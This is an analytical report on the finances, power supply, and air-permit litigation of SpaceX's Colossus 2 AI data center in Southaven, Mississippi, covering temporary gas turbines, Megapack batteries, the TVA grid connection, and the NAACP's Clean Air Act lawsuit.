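The second-quarter loss comes from SiliconANGLE (2026). The third-quarter result follows from figures in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which $2.37 billion came from the segment that includes its Starlink satellite internet business. The space and AI segments together must have earned the other $420 million. If the space segment lost money, as it had in 2025 and early 2026, the AI segment made a profit. The AI segment's revenue had nearly tripled in one quarter to $7.56 billion, helped by renting out computing capacity.

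In the first nine months of 2026, SpaceX spent about $40 billion on AI, twice what xAI had promised for Southaven. It can clearly raise the money, but its accounts don't show how much of this spending went to Mississippi. They confirm that computers are the main expense. The value of SpaceX's servers and networking equipment, before depreciation, rose from $6.9 billion to $22.7 billion during 2025. That increase is larger than the AI segment's capital spending for the year, partly because SpaceX had not yet paid for all the equipment it had received. At the end of 2025, the whole company owed $7.1 billion for equipment and other property, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

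Before depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring costs, the AI segment lost $1.2 billion in 2025. Together with $12.7 billion of capital spending, that meant it needed about $14 billion from elsewhere. The loss figure leaves out depreciation because capital spending already includes the full price of the servers SpaceX buys, so including both would count some chips twice. By the same measure, Starlink's segment could cover only about $3 billion after paying for its own satellites and equipment. Most of the rest had to come from investors and lenders. In 2025 the combined companies raised $18.8 billion from selling shares and $16.1 billion from new borrowing, while repaying $6.9 billion of debt.

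SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said in August that investors should expect similar capital spending in the next two quarters, according to Fortune (2026). Analysts cited by Gerut expect the whole company to spend about $70 billion on capital projects in 2026 and $197 billion in 2028. They also expect its debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The starting figure is wrong because the S-1 gives $50.7 billion as total liabilities at the end of 2025, including unpaid bills and customer prepayments. Debt and finance leases came to about $23 billion, so an increase to $350 billion would be about fifteenfold rather than sevenfold.

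SpaceX has not committed to spending on that scale. It tells investors in its S-1 that if it needs less data center capacity than expected, or needs it later, it may cut AI spending and use the money elsewhere. It would still owe Valor the lease payments, but it could scale back its promise to Southaven much more easily.

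## Powering the buildings without a grid connection

Colossus 2 ran for its first year almost entirely on electricity that xAI generated itself. The company installed gas turbines on the site of the former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven and ran private lines from there to its data centers. The complex got its first large connection to the public grid only in late November 2026.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, generates Memphis's electricity, and the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), delivers it. When TVA's board approved power for Colossus 1 in November 2024, its chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said TVA has an obligation to serve: "our answer will always be yes, but it can be conditioned by when" (LPM, 2024).

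xAI's problem was the wait for a grid connection. Utilities told Musk's team that connecting its first cluster would take several years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, and in Virginia such waits exceed five years. In May 2025, MLGW was still studying options for Colossus 2 that ranged from 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts, and xAI had not yet made a final request. The first chips at Colossus 2 still came online five months later.

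### The old power plant

The first Colossus 2 building was a poor place for turbines because it had only a small domestic gas line. Generating one gigawatt takes about 225 million cubic feet of gas a day, assuming 35 percent efficiency, which is reasonable for small turbines. Politics was also an obstacle, because the Greater Memphis Chamber had announced in May 2025 that the company would not put turbines for the project in Memphis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, *xAI's Colossus 2*, 2025).

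The Duke Energy site was across the state line but close enough to supply the building directly. It still had high-voltage lines to a nearby 200-megawatt TVA gas plant. xAI sends its own power to the data centers over medium-voltage lines, which are adequate for a mile or two, though carrying a gigawatt takes many circuits. Engineers call this arrangement "behind the meter" because the customer generates the power on its own side of the utility's meter.

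A private power plant needs its own spare generators because it cannot rely on the hundreds of others that can make up for a failed one on the public grid. If the plant cannot supply enough power, the computers have to slow down or stop. In May 2026, when opponents asked a court to shut the turbines down, the company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

### Temporary turbines

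A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the expanding exhaust to spin a generator. Large power stations often use the hot exhaust to make steam and generate more electricity from the same fuel. xAI gave up that efficiency for speed by using temporary turbines that came on trailers, already assembled, and could start generating power soon after they arrived.

The main supplier at first was Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out turbines. By September 2025, xAI accounted for 1,140 megawatts, or 67 percent, of Solaris's orders. About 240 megawatts of that was at Colossus 1. The other 900 megawatts were to belong to a joint venture owned 50.1 percent by Solaris and 49.9 percent by xAI. Solaris expected to have all 1,140 megawatts running by the second quarter of 2027, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

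That was too slow for xAI. Southaven had about 1.3 gigawatts of temporary turbines by May 2026, so at least 400 megawatts must have come from outside the joint venture's planned fleet. Cleanview's counts show how quickly the number of turbines at the site grew. The table's July figures come from Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | Generating capacity |
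|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | — |
| Late 2025 | 27 | 495 megawatts |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | About 1,300 megawatts |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 megawatts |
| End of August 2026 | 58 | About 1,490 megawatts (estimate) |

These figures come from different kinds of evidence. Cleanview counted 59 turbines in satellite images when the latest number MDEQ had confirmed was 46. Regulators counted 69, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. For the end of August, the table subtracts the 11 turbines that SpaceXAI said it had powered down (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*) and assumes they were of average size.

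The increase in capacity between May and July looks suspicious. Ten more turbines added 475 megawatts, or nearly 48 megawatts each, but the largest temporary model identified at the site produces 35. Perhaps the company replaced some small turbines with bigger ones. Otherwise, Cleanview's estimate for May was probably too low or the July figure too high.

SpaceX has also been buying turbines instead of renting them. On April 30, 2026, it agreed to pay about $2 billion for mobile gas turbines and related equipment, and it had signed another $925 million in orders through 2029 during the first quarter. Together these come to about $2.9 billion, which matches the headline of Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*. The lower total of $2.8 billion, which The Next Web also gives, seems to include only the largest first-quarter order, for $805 million.

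SpaceXAI spent $2 billion on mobile turbines just before promising to remove them. *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the company agreed with MDEQ in July to take all 69 temporary units out of Southaven. Turbines on trailers can be reused elsewhere, and SemiAnalysis lists their relocation among the subjects of its November report on SpaceX's expansion, so the company may be building a fleet that it can move between data centers.

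### The permanent plant

In March 2026, MDEQ approved 41 permanent turbines for the site. They are separate machines from the temporary ones, so the company can't meet its obligation simply by reclassifying what is already there. The permit covers three models:

- 17 Titan 130 turbines × 16.5 megawatts = 280.5 megawatts
- 16 Titan 350 turbines × 35 megawatts = 560 megawatts
- 8 ProEnergy turbines × 50 megawatts = 400 megawatts
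- Total = 1,240.5 megawatts, or about 1.24 gigawatts

Solar Turbines, a subsidiary of the machinery maker Caterpillar, makes the two Titan models, which burn gas despite the company's name. The ProEnergy machines are converted jet engines. *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes them as refurbished engines that let data centers avoid years of waiting for a grid connection.

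None of the 41 turbines was in place in mid-May. By early November, the company was using all eight ProEnergy turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. Those eight are a fifth of the machines but almost a third of the planned capacity. The state of the other 33 is unclear. In late September, the headline of *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) still described the plant as under construction and as necessary to bring the company's computers fully online.

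In late 2025 xAI ordered five much larger gas turbines, with a total capacity of 1,900 megawatts, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility. Musk confirmed the order on X. The turbines are "H-class", the kind that utilities install in large power stations. Each can generate 380 megawatts, enough to replace 23 of the Titan 130s, and uses less fuel per unit of electricity. The March permit does not cover any of them.

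Big turbines also make a private supply more fragile. If a Titan 130 fails, the site loses 16.5 megawatts, which the other machines can easily make up. If a Doosan turbine failed, the site would lose 380 megawatts at once, so the company would need that much in reserve or a very large battery to fill the gap while other turbines start.

### Why training makes power demand swing

Large training runs strain generators even when nothing fails, because the cluster's power demand can rise and fall every few seconds. The GPUs all calculate at the same time, then stop to exchange results before the next step. Each GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and much less while it waits for the others. Demand drops even more sharply if the job crashes or pauses to save its progress.

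Inference doesn't cause the same problem. Millions of users ask questions at different moments, and the small changes in demand mostly cancel out.

A turbine can't change its output fast enough to match these swings. When demand jumps, the generator slows down slightly until the controls feed in more fuel, and the frequency of the current falls below the normal 60 cycles per second. When demand drops, the generator speeds up. If the frequency strays too far, protective equipment disconnects the turbine to prevent damage, which puts more strain on the others. In the worst case, the whole site loses power. Unlike a national grid, a private network of a few dozen turbines is too small to absorb most such swings.

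xAI handles swings in the GPUs' power demand with Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers with electronics that can switch between charging and discharging in a fraction of a second. According to Electrek, the Megapacks buffer power from both the grid and the on-site generators to keep training running. The batteries store surplus power when the GPUs pause and release it when the GPUs resume, so the turbines can run at a nearly constant output.

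A rough example shows how much battery this takes. The second cluster at Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB300s, has about 251 megawatts of IT power. Suppose it alternates between full and half power every two seconds:

- The turbines supply the average, about 188 megawatts.
- At full power, the batteries add the missing 63 megawatts.
- At half power, the batteries absorb the extra 63 megawatts.
- 63 megawatts × 2 seconds = 126 megajoules, or 35 kilowatt-hours.

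Tesla's Megapack 2 XL stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours, more than a hundred times the energy each swing requires, so the number of Megapacks needed depends on how fast each one can deliver energy. Cleanview's figures for the batteries at Colossus 1 work out to either 1 or 1.9 megawatts per Megapack, probably because Tesla sells one version that discharges over four hours and another that discharges over two. At 1 megawatt each, this cluster would need 63 Megapacks, and a complex five times as large would need a little over 300.

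Colossus 2 already had many more than that in July 2026. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 in a satellite image. Neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI had confirmed the number by mid-September, according to Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). In November, SemiAnalysis's *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reported that 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries were already being installed, with more to come. That equals about 1,500 of the 3.9-megawatt-hour units, and is almost six times the roughly 1 gigawatt-hour of buffering xAI had once planned.

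The company probably bought most of the batteries so that the data centers could run for hours when other power is short. It wouldn't need so much storage just to smooth out power swings lasting a few seconds.

### Does the power match the computers?

The turbine counts make it possible to check whether the site could run the computers it is thought to have. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power in mid-June 2026 and 1,246 megawatts at the end of November. If cooling and other overhead add 20 percent, the site needs:

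- 946 megawatts × 1.2 = 1,135 megawatts, or about 1.14 gigawatts
- 1,246 megawatts × 1.2 = 1,495 megawatts, or about 1.5 gigawatts

The plant also needs spare turbines. If one in ten is out of service, 100 megawatts of turbines reliably provide 90 megawatts, which is enough for 75 megawatts of IT power. The table applies this ratio to each stage of the plant.

| Power supply | Generating capacity | IT power it could support |
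|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines in May 2026 | 1,300 megawatts | 975 megawatts |
| Temporary turbines in July 2026 | 1,775 megawatts | 1,330 megawatts |
| 58 temporary and 8 permanent turbines, November 2026 | 1,890 megawatts | 1,420 megawatts |
| All 41 permanent turbines alone | 1,240 megawatts | 930 megawatts |

On these assumptions, the turbines present in May were just enough to power the computers installed by mid-June. They could not have supplied the 1,246 megawatts needed in November, but the turbines present in July could have. The growth in turbines therefore fits Epoch AI's estimates of the growth in computers.

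The November row is an upper limit, because SpaceXAI said it would keep removing temporary turbines after August and no later count is available. The company was probably able to switch off 11 of them that summer because it had not yet added the next group of computers. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI for a total of 1.29 gigawatts of IT power in September. That seems to cover both complexes, since 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 and 340 at Colossus 1 make 1,286. If so, Colossus 2 still needed only about 1,135 megawatts of generation, and the 58 remaining turbines could produce about 1,490.

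Hot weather could make the balance between power supply and demand much tighter. Gas turbines produce less in the heat because warm air is thinner, and they can lose a tenth or more of their rated output on a summer afternoon in Memphis, when cooling systems need the most power. With one turbine in ten out of service and another tenth of the output lost to heat, the May fleet would have supplied only about 1,050 megawatts, less than the computers installed by mid-June needed at full load. That may be one reason the company kept adding turbines until July.

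The other is the overhead, which Epoch AI usually assumes to be 40 percent for a company like SpaceXAI. At that rate, 1,246 megawatts of IT power would need about 1,745 megawatts of generation, and even the July fleet would have had almost no spare capacity. Average demand is lower, and the batteries can cover short peaks, but power plant planners can't rely on either if all the GPUs may run at full speed for weeks.

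The permanent plant looks too small in either case. With a tenth of its turbines out of service, it could support about as much computing as Colossus 2 had in June. By November the complex had about a third more computing, and Gun Range and Spam were still to come. Once the temporary turbines are gone, SpaceXAI will need another source of power for part of what it has already built.

### The connection to the public grid

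Until late 2026 the grid supplied almost nothing to Colossus 2. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) summarizes reporting by the Commercial Appeal, a Memphis newspaper, that MLGW provided less than 160 megawatts to the two Memphis campuses together. Colossus 1 alone had a 150-megawatt connection, so there can't have been much left for Colossus 2. Cleanview believes that a second substation raised Colossus 1's connection to 300 megawatts, but a customer can draw much less power than its connection allows.

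On August 20, 2026, TVA's board approved a request by SpaceXAI's affiliate MZX Tech to become a direct TVA customer. The company was to build the necessary power lines and transformers itself and pay a new rate for data centers, about 10 percent higher than before.

Techstrong.it reports that the company asked for 100 megawatts for two buildings, the first Colossus 2 building and Minihard, but the amount approved is unclear. TVA (2026) announced the decision only as "Load Greater than 100 megawatts," without naming the customer. TVA has a separate procedure for customers that need more than 100 megawatts, so the phrase probably describes a category and not the amount, which could be anywhere from just over 100 megawatts to a gigawatt or more.

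On November 29, Musk wrote that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt," or 500,000 volts, and that the link would add almost a gigawatt of power. TVA then publicly welcomed SpaceX as a customer and mentioned the large batteries on the site. By December 1, Colossus 2 was drawing power from the grid, according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026). TVA and SpaceX did not immediately answer questions about the terms or the expected peak load.

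The voltage supports Musk's claim about the size of the link. Lines at 500,000 volts can usually carry a gigawatt or more, and building one to deliver 100 megawatts would waste money. The line's capacity doesn't mean that TVA will supply a gigawatt at all hours. TVA's current construction program is planned to add 4,120 megawatts of generating capacity, and this one customer could use nearly a quarter of that. TVA says the connection should not affect rates or power supply in Memphis, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*.

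The difference between 100 megawatts and almost a gigawatt will matter most after July 2027, the deadline for removing the temporary turbines. With the permanent plant and 100 megawatts from the grid, SpaceXAI could support about 1,015 megawatts of IT power. That is less than it already has, so it would have to turn off some of its computers or find more power. With 950 megawatts from the grid, it could support about 1,720 megawatts, enough to add several hundred megawatts of new computers.

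### SemiAnalysis's power gap and the batteries

SpaceX is adding data centers so fast that it often finds power for them only after construction has begun, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In early November they counted more than 9 gigawatts of data center capacity on the way at Musk's sites but only a little over 8 gigawatts of power. These are rounded minimums, so the gap could be well above or below a gigawatt. The totals also include sites in Texas and elsewhere, and the researchers don't say publicly how much of the shortage would be at Colossus 2.

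Musk announced the TVA connection less than four weeks later. It is about as large as the gap but may not close it, because SemiAnalysis may already have included expected grid power in its 8-gigawatt figure, and some of the missing power may be needed hundreds of miles from Memphis.

Batteries can't make up for a permanent power shortage because they have to take in all the energy they later release, plus extra to cover losses. They are useful when a utility has enough power for most of the day but not at the peak. In 2024, TVA required xAI to develop a program to reduce its demand at peak times as a condition of serving Colossus 1. A data center with large batteries can do this without turning off its GPUs, for example by charging the batteries at night and using them when TVA asks it to cut back.

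The batteries going in at Colossus 2 are about the right size to let the campus leave the grid for four hours when TVA calls for a reduction, a use Novaknown describes. If the complex needs 1.5 gigawatts, their 5.9 gigawatt-hours would run everything for nearly four hours, assuming the equipment can discharge that fast. If the turbines keep running and the batteries only have to replace a gigawatt of grid power, they would last almost six hours.

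Recharging the batteries over the other 18 hours of the day would take about 330 megawatts, or somewhat more with losses, on top of what the computers use. TVA can probably spare that on an ordinary night. It may not be able to during several days of extreme cold or heat, and then the company would have to rely on its turbines or reduce its computing.

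## Turbine permits, lawsuits and complaints from neighbors

xAI ran its temporary turbines in Southaven without air permits because MDEQ, the state's environmental regulator, told the company it didn't need any. The NAACP, a civil rights organization with members living near the plant, sued in April 2026. The dispute turns on whether a gas turbine on a trailer is a mobile engine, which Mississippi exempts, or a stationary source of pollution, which needs a permit under the federal Clean Air Act before construction starts. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources, but the ruling did not order the company to switch them off.

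### Mobile engine or stationary source

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets air quality standards and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves a state's plan, federal courts can enforce it. Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source, which it defines as a building, structure, facility or installation that may emit regulated pollutants. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of one of these pollutants a year also needs a stricter federal permit. To get it, the owner must show through computer modeling that the plant won't push the region's air over the limits, and must install the best available pollution controls.

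On July 25, 2025, an xAI vice president wrote to MDEQ about the company's plans for temporary turbines. Four days later, MDEQ replied in a two-paragraph letter that it considered the turbines "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because each would stay in Southaven for less than 12 months. According to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), neither letter cited any law that exempts temporary sources. The 12-month limit may come from the federal definition of a nonroad engine, which excludes portable engines that stay in one place for longer.

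The NAACP's argument depends on the EPA's definition of a nonroad engine. Mississippi exempts mobile sources but doesn't define them. EPA regulations define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. A turbine on a parked trailer doesn't propel itself or carry anything, so it could only be a nonroad engine, like a portable generator on a building site. However, the definition excludes engines covered by the EPA's performance standards for new stationary equipment, which apply to gas turbines that can burn more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour.

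That threshold equals about 2.9 megawatts of fuel. A 16.5-megawatt turbine with an efficiency of 35 percent burns about 47 megawatts of fuel, sixteen times as much. If the NAACP reads the definitions correctly, the turbines are too big to be nonroad engines, no matter how they are mounted or how long they stay.

The EPA revised the standards for turbines in a rule published on January 15, 2026. Under the rule, a turbine is stationary if it is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function," and it may "be mounted on a vehicle for portability." The EPA wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources rather than nonroad engines. That statement makes it harder for xAI to argue that the rule changed the law after the first turbines had arrived.

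Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* goes a little further than these passages, which classify the turbines as stationary. Earthjustice, one of two nonprofit law organizations representing the NAACP, writes that the EPA "ruled such turbines require permits before they can run." The duty to get a permit comes from other parts of the law, which apply once a turbine is classified as stationary.

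The turbines don't look very mobile. One common model is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, and a larger one weighs more than 400,000. According to the NAACP, the company put them on concrete pads, ran gas and water lines to each one and installed 17 transformers. The NAACP also points out that Mississippi's rules let the state issue a single permit covering several locations for facilities that stay at each site only temporarily. Such a permit would be unnecessary if temporary facilities didn't need one.

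The company's best argument is that it asked the regulator first and got written approval, which would give it a reasonable claim to leniency. *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* describes a letter from Governor Tate Reeves that supports this account. Reeves wrote that MDEQ had determined the turbines to be mobile sources and had authorized them to power the site until the permanent plant was ready.

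But xAI also had reason to doubt the advice. On July 2, 2025, about three weeks before xAI wrote to MDEQ, Shelby County, Tennessee, issued a permit for 15 turbines at Colossus 1, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online chronology. The permit required equipment to remove nitrogen oxides from the turbines' exhaust. Some of the turbines that xAI then installed in Southaven were the same model.

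### The permit for the permanent plant

The permit that MDEQ issued in March 2026 for the 41 permanent turbines does not remove any liability for the temporary ones. Under Mississippi's rules, a later permit does not release an owner from liability for building without one.

The permit hearing took place on March 10, an election day, nearly three hours from the neighborhoods around the plant. The NAACP (2026) had asked the state to move it, and said the decision ignored residents' concerns about air quality. The Southern Environmental Law Center, the other organization representing the NAACP, appealed the permit on April 9 (Hardiman, *XAI Mississippi air permit appealed by SELC*).

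Shannon Samsa, a member of the local Safe and Sound Coalition, said officials "had every opportunity to slow this process down." The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) objects that the permanent plant would still be one of the area's largest sources of smog-forming pollution and would emit formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

The NAACP's lawsuit makes it more urgent for SpaceXAI to replace its temporary turbines with permanent ones, but the appeal, if successful, could delay the permanent ones. Opponents consider the two challenges consistent because they think the company should have waited for proper permits before running either set of turbines. If the company lost both cases, the complex would depend on the public grid.

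### The lawsuit and the request for an injunction

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, but some types of claims require 60 days' notice. The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sent their notice to xAI, MDEQ and the EPA on February 13, 2026, and sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14. They claim that the company built a stationary source without the permit Mississippi requires and that it lacked the stricter federal permit for a large source. They also argue that MDEQ had no authority to exempt the turbines, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*.

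The plaintiffs want the court to stop the turbines until they have permits and pollution controls. They also want civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, as reported by Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The company began installing turbines on August 1, 2025, 455 days before the ruling of October 30, 2026. The maximum for that period would be:

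- 455 days × $124,426 = about $56.6 million for one continuous violation
- $56.6 million × 2 claims = about $113 million

SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of about $82 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A judge could multiply the penalty by counting each turbine as a separate violation, or could set it far below the maximum. Either way, the company is probably most concerned that it might have to shut down the turbines.

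The company kept adding turbines after it learned of the planned lawsuit. It had 27 on March 3 and 33 on April 14, according to aerial and satellite images cited by the NAACP. By mid-May it had 57, according to court filings cited in International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk’s xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continued. To get one, it has to show that it will probably win, that its members will probably suffer harm that money can't repair, that this harm outweighs the harm an injunction would cause the company, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

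The company replied that its data centers could not run without the turbines, and repeated the argument in an October brief to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), the company wrote that an injunction would mean "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function," with "billions of dollars in financial losses." It also wrote that the Southaven facilities support other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If only part of the power were lost, SpaceXAI might be able to keep Grok running by doing less computing for others, though its contracts could limit that.

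The argument weakened in late November, when Colossus 2 connected to the public grid. If the grid supplies 950 megawatts, close to the figure Musk gave, and the eight permanent turbines in use by early November supply another 400, the complex has 1,350 megawatts without any temporary turbines. That is about 90% of the roughly 1,500 megawatts it would need at full load, so most of the computers could keep running, though with no reserve for breakdowns. If the grid supplies only 100 megawatts, the total is 500, a third of what the complex needs, and shutting down the temporary turbines would do far more damage.

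### The order to remove the temporary turbines

On July 30, 2026, two days short of a year after the first turbines arrived in Southaven, MDEQ issued an order setting a schedule for removing all 69. Nguyen reported that SpaceXAI agreed to the schedule and said it was "rapidly removing" the turbines as the permanent plant came online. The company says the order proves the turbines are "truly temporary" because it gives each one an enforceable retirement date.

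But the order also lets 13 of the turbines run past the 12-month limit that MDEQ originally set as a condition of the exemption, Our Tupelo reports. Three of them can run for up to five months past it.

Most of the others can comply with the 12-month limit while the site runs on temporary power for much longer, because the limit applies to each turbine separately. A turbine that arrived in July 2026 can stay until July 2027, so Southaven could have temporary turbines for nearly two years in all. The NAACP warned about this in May, when it argued against giving exemptions "on an installment plan" to a company with a rotating fleet.

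### The Justice Department's attempt to end the case

The federal government usually enforces the Clean Air Act against polluters, but here it sided with the company. On June 15, the Justice Department filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. The department argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, so citizens could not use the Act to "seek relief the governmental enforcers choose to forgo."

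The Justice Department also argued that the case threatened national security. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models suitable for national security work. He said the US military had used the government version in attacks on Iran, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Mississippi Today's reporting. He also warned that the military would suffer if xAI could not keep improving Grok. The need to improve Grok is a stronger argument for keeping Colossus 2 running than the military's use of the existing model, since training a new model takes far more computers in one place than serving one customer does, but it doesn't show that the military needs the whole complex.

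Governor Reeves and the company also supported dismissal, and the company argued that the NAACP had no right to sue (Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)). Abre' Conner, the NAACP's director of environmental and climate justice, called the Clean Air Act "a bedrock insurance policy" for communities harmed by polluters.

The case matters beyond Southaven because nearly every major federal environmental law lets citizens sue. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, it was unsettled whether citizens could sue when the EPA had declined to require a permit. If the government could end any such suit, citizens could sue only when it didn't object. Otherwise, a company could still face a lawsuit after getting approval from its state regulator and even support from the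 federal government.

In July, the Justice Department said that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin supported its motion too. This corrected an apparent mistake in the original filing, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). The mistake was probably about who could join, because the Clean Air Act gives that right to the EPA's administrator.

The court had not ruled on the motion by mid-September. On September 18, the government treated the delay as a refusal, appealed to the Fifth Circuit, and asked it to pause the case. The company's October brief supported that request. The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case, and the trial judge, Debra M. Brown, later called the appeal premature, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ’s xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

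### The rulings of October 2026

On October 19, Brown ruled that the EPA's administrator could join the lawsuit but could not end it over the plaintiffs' objection. The government had until October 23 to file a pleading if it wanted to take part. In that pleading, it asked the court to declare that the lawsuit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States," according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

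The government's filing was technically a crossclaim, a claim by one party in a lawsuit against another party on the same side. The headline of Moltzen (2026), *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, instead describes it as a new suit against the NAACP. Brown had rejected nearly the same argument four days before the filing, so the government was probably preserving it for an appeal.

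On October 30, Brown rejected the company's motion to dismiss. She ruled that the NAACP had the right to sue under the Clean Air Act (also reported in Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*) and that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. She also upheld the law that allows citizens to sue, writing that they act on their own behalf and "are not exercising the federal government’s executive power."

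In the ruling, Brown wrote that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI that it considered the turbines exempt, although the court was not bound by that view. The finding could help the company argue for a lower penalty, since a judge can consider whether a polluter tried in good faith to comply. It is less likely to help the company avoid liability. The NAACP argues that the Clean Air Act imposes strict liability, under which an owner can break the law without intending to.

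Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) emphasizes that Brown has not yet decided whether the company violated the Act. But without the mobile exemption, the company has few obvious defenses left. It doesn't claim to have had permits for the temporary turbines, and it installed them with MDEQ's knowledge. The hardest remaining question is what the court should order. The October rulings did not decide whether to grant the injunction. The temporary turbines may be gone before a final judgment, in which case the company could lose the lawsuit without having to switch off any turbine it still needed.

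### What the turbines could emit

The turbines' main pollutants are nitrogen oxides, which form when air gets very hot in the combustion chamber. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The turbines also emit fine particles, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde.

Most published figures show potential emissions, the amount a plant could release in a year if no permit limited its operation. Actual emissions are lower if turbines are idle or run below full power. The table gives the basis for each figure.

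| Turbines | Nitrogen oxides per year | Fine particles per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 temporary turbines | 1,733 tons | 182 tons | Plaintiffs' engineering estimate of potential emissions |
| 33 temporary turbines | 2,508 tons | 236 tons | Plaintiffs' engineering estimate of potential emissions |
| Temporary turbines, later estimate | Over 5,000 tons | — | Allegation in the lawsuit |
| 41 permanent turbines | Almost 425 tons | — | Company's modeling for its permit |

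The plaintiffs' expert used manufacturers' specifications for the turbines. The later estimate, from Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, presumably reflects the much larger number of turbines on the site by summer. The article also gives a figure of 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, while Earthjustice had estimated up to 19 tons from the first 27 turbines.

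None of these figures comes from measuring the turbines' exhaust. The NAACP says the company did not do the emissions monitoring that a permit would have required. So the lack of a permit also makes it harder to find out how much the turbines polluted.

The estimates do show how much difference pollution controls make. The first 27 turbines could generate 495 megawatts, and the permanent plant about 1,240:

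- 1,733 tons ÷ 495 megawatts = 3.5 tons of nitrogen oxides per megawatt
- 425 tons ÷ 1,240 megawatts = 0.34 tons per megawatt

The permanent plant should therefore emit about a tenth as much for each megawatt. That is consistent with selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The EPA says these systems are often designed to remove more than 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides. According to the NAACP, only the 14 smallest of the 33 temporary turbines had suitable controls in May.

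The NAACP also says that the first 27 turbines made the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the 11 counties around Memphis. The next largest source emitted 743 tons, according to the EPA's 2020 inventory. This comparison favors the NAACP's argument because it sets the turbines' potential emissions against another plant's reported emissions. But the turbines would have passed 743 tons at 43 percent of their potential emissions, which a plant supplying data centers day and night could easily have reached, so the claim is probably right.

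### Air quality and health

The plant is half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice. Some NAACP members live less than a mile away. One couple, both cancer survivors with heart conditions, worry about gardening, grilling and walking in their neighborhood. Their fears may be reasonable, but they aren't evidence that the turbines have made anyone ill.

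In modeling submitted to get its permit, MZX Tech calculated that emissions from the permanent plant would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers from the stacks, far enough to reach a large part of Memphis. Regulators use these levels to decide which plants need closer study, and exceeding them doesn't mean the air is unsafe. But the temporary turbines could emit far more nitrogen oxides than the plant in the model.

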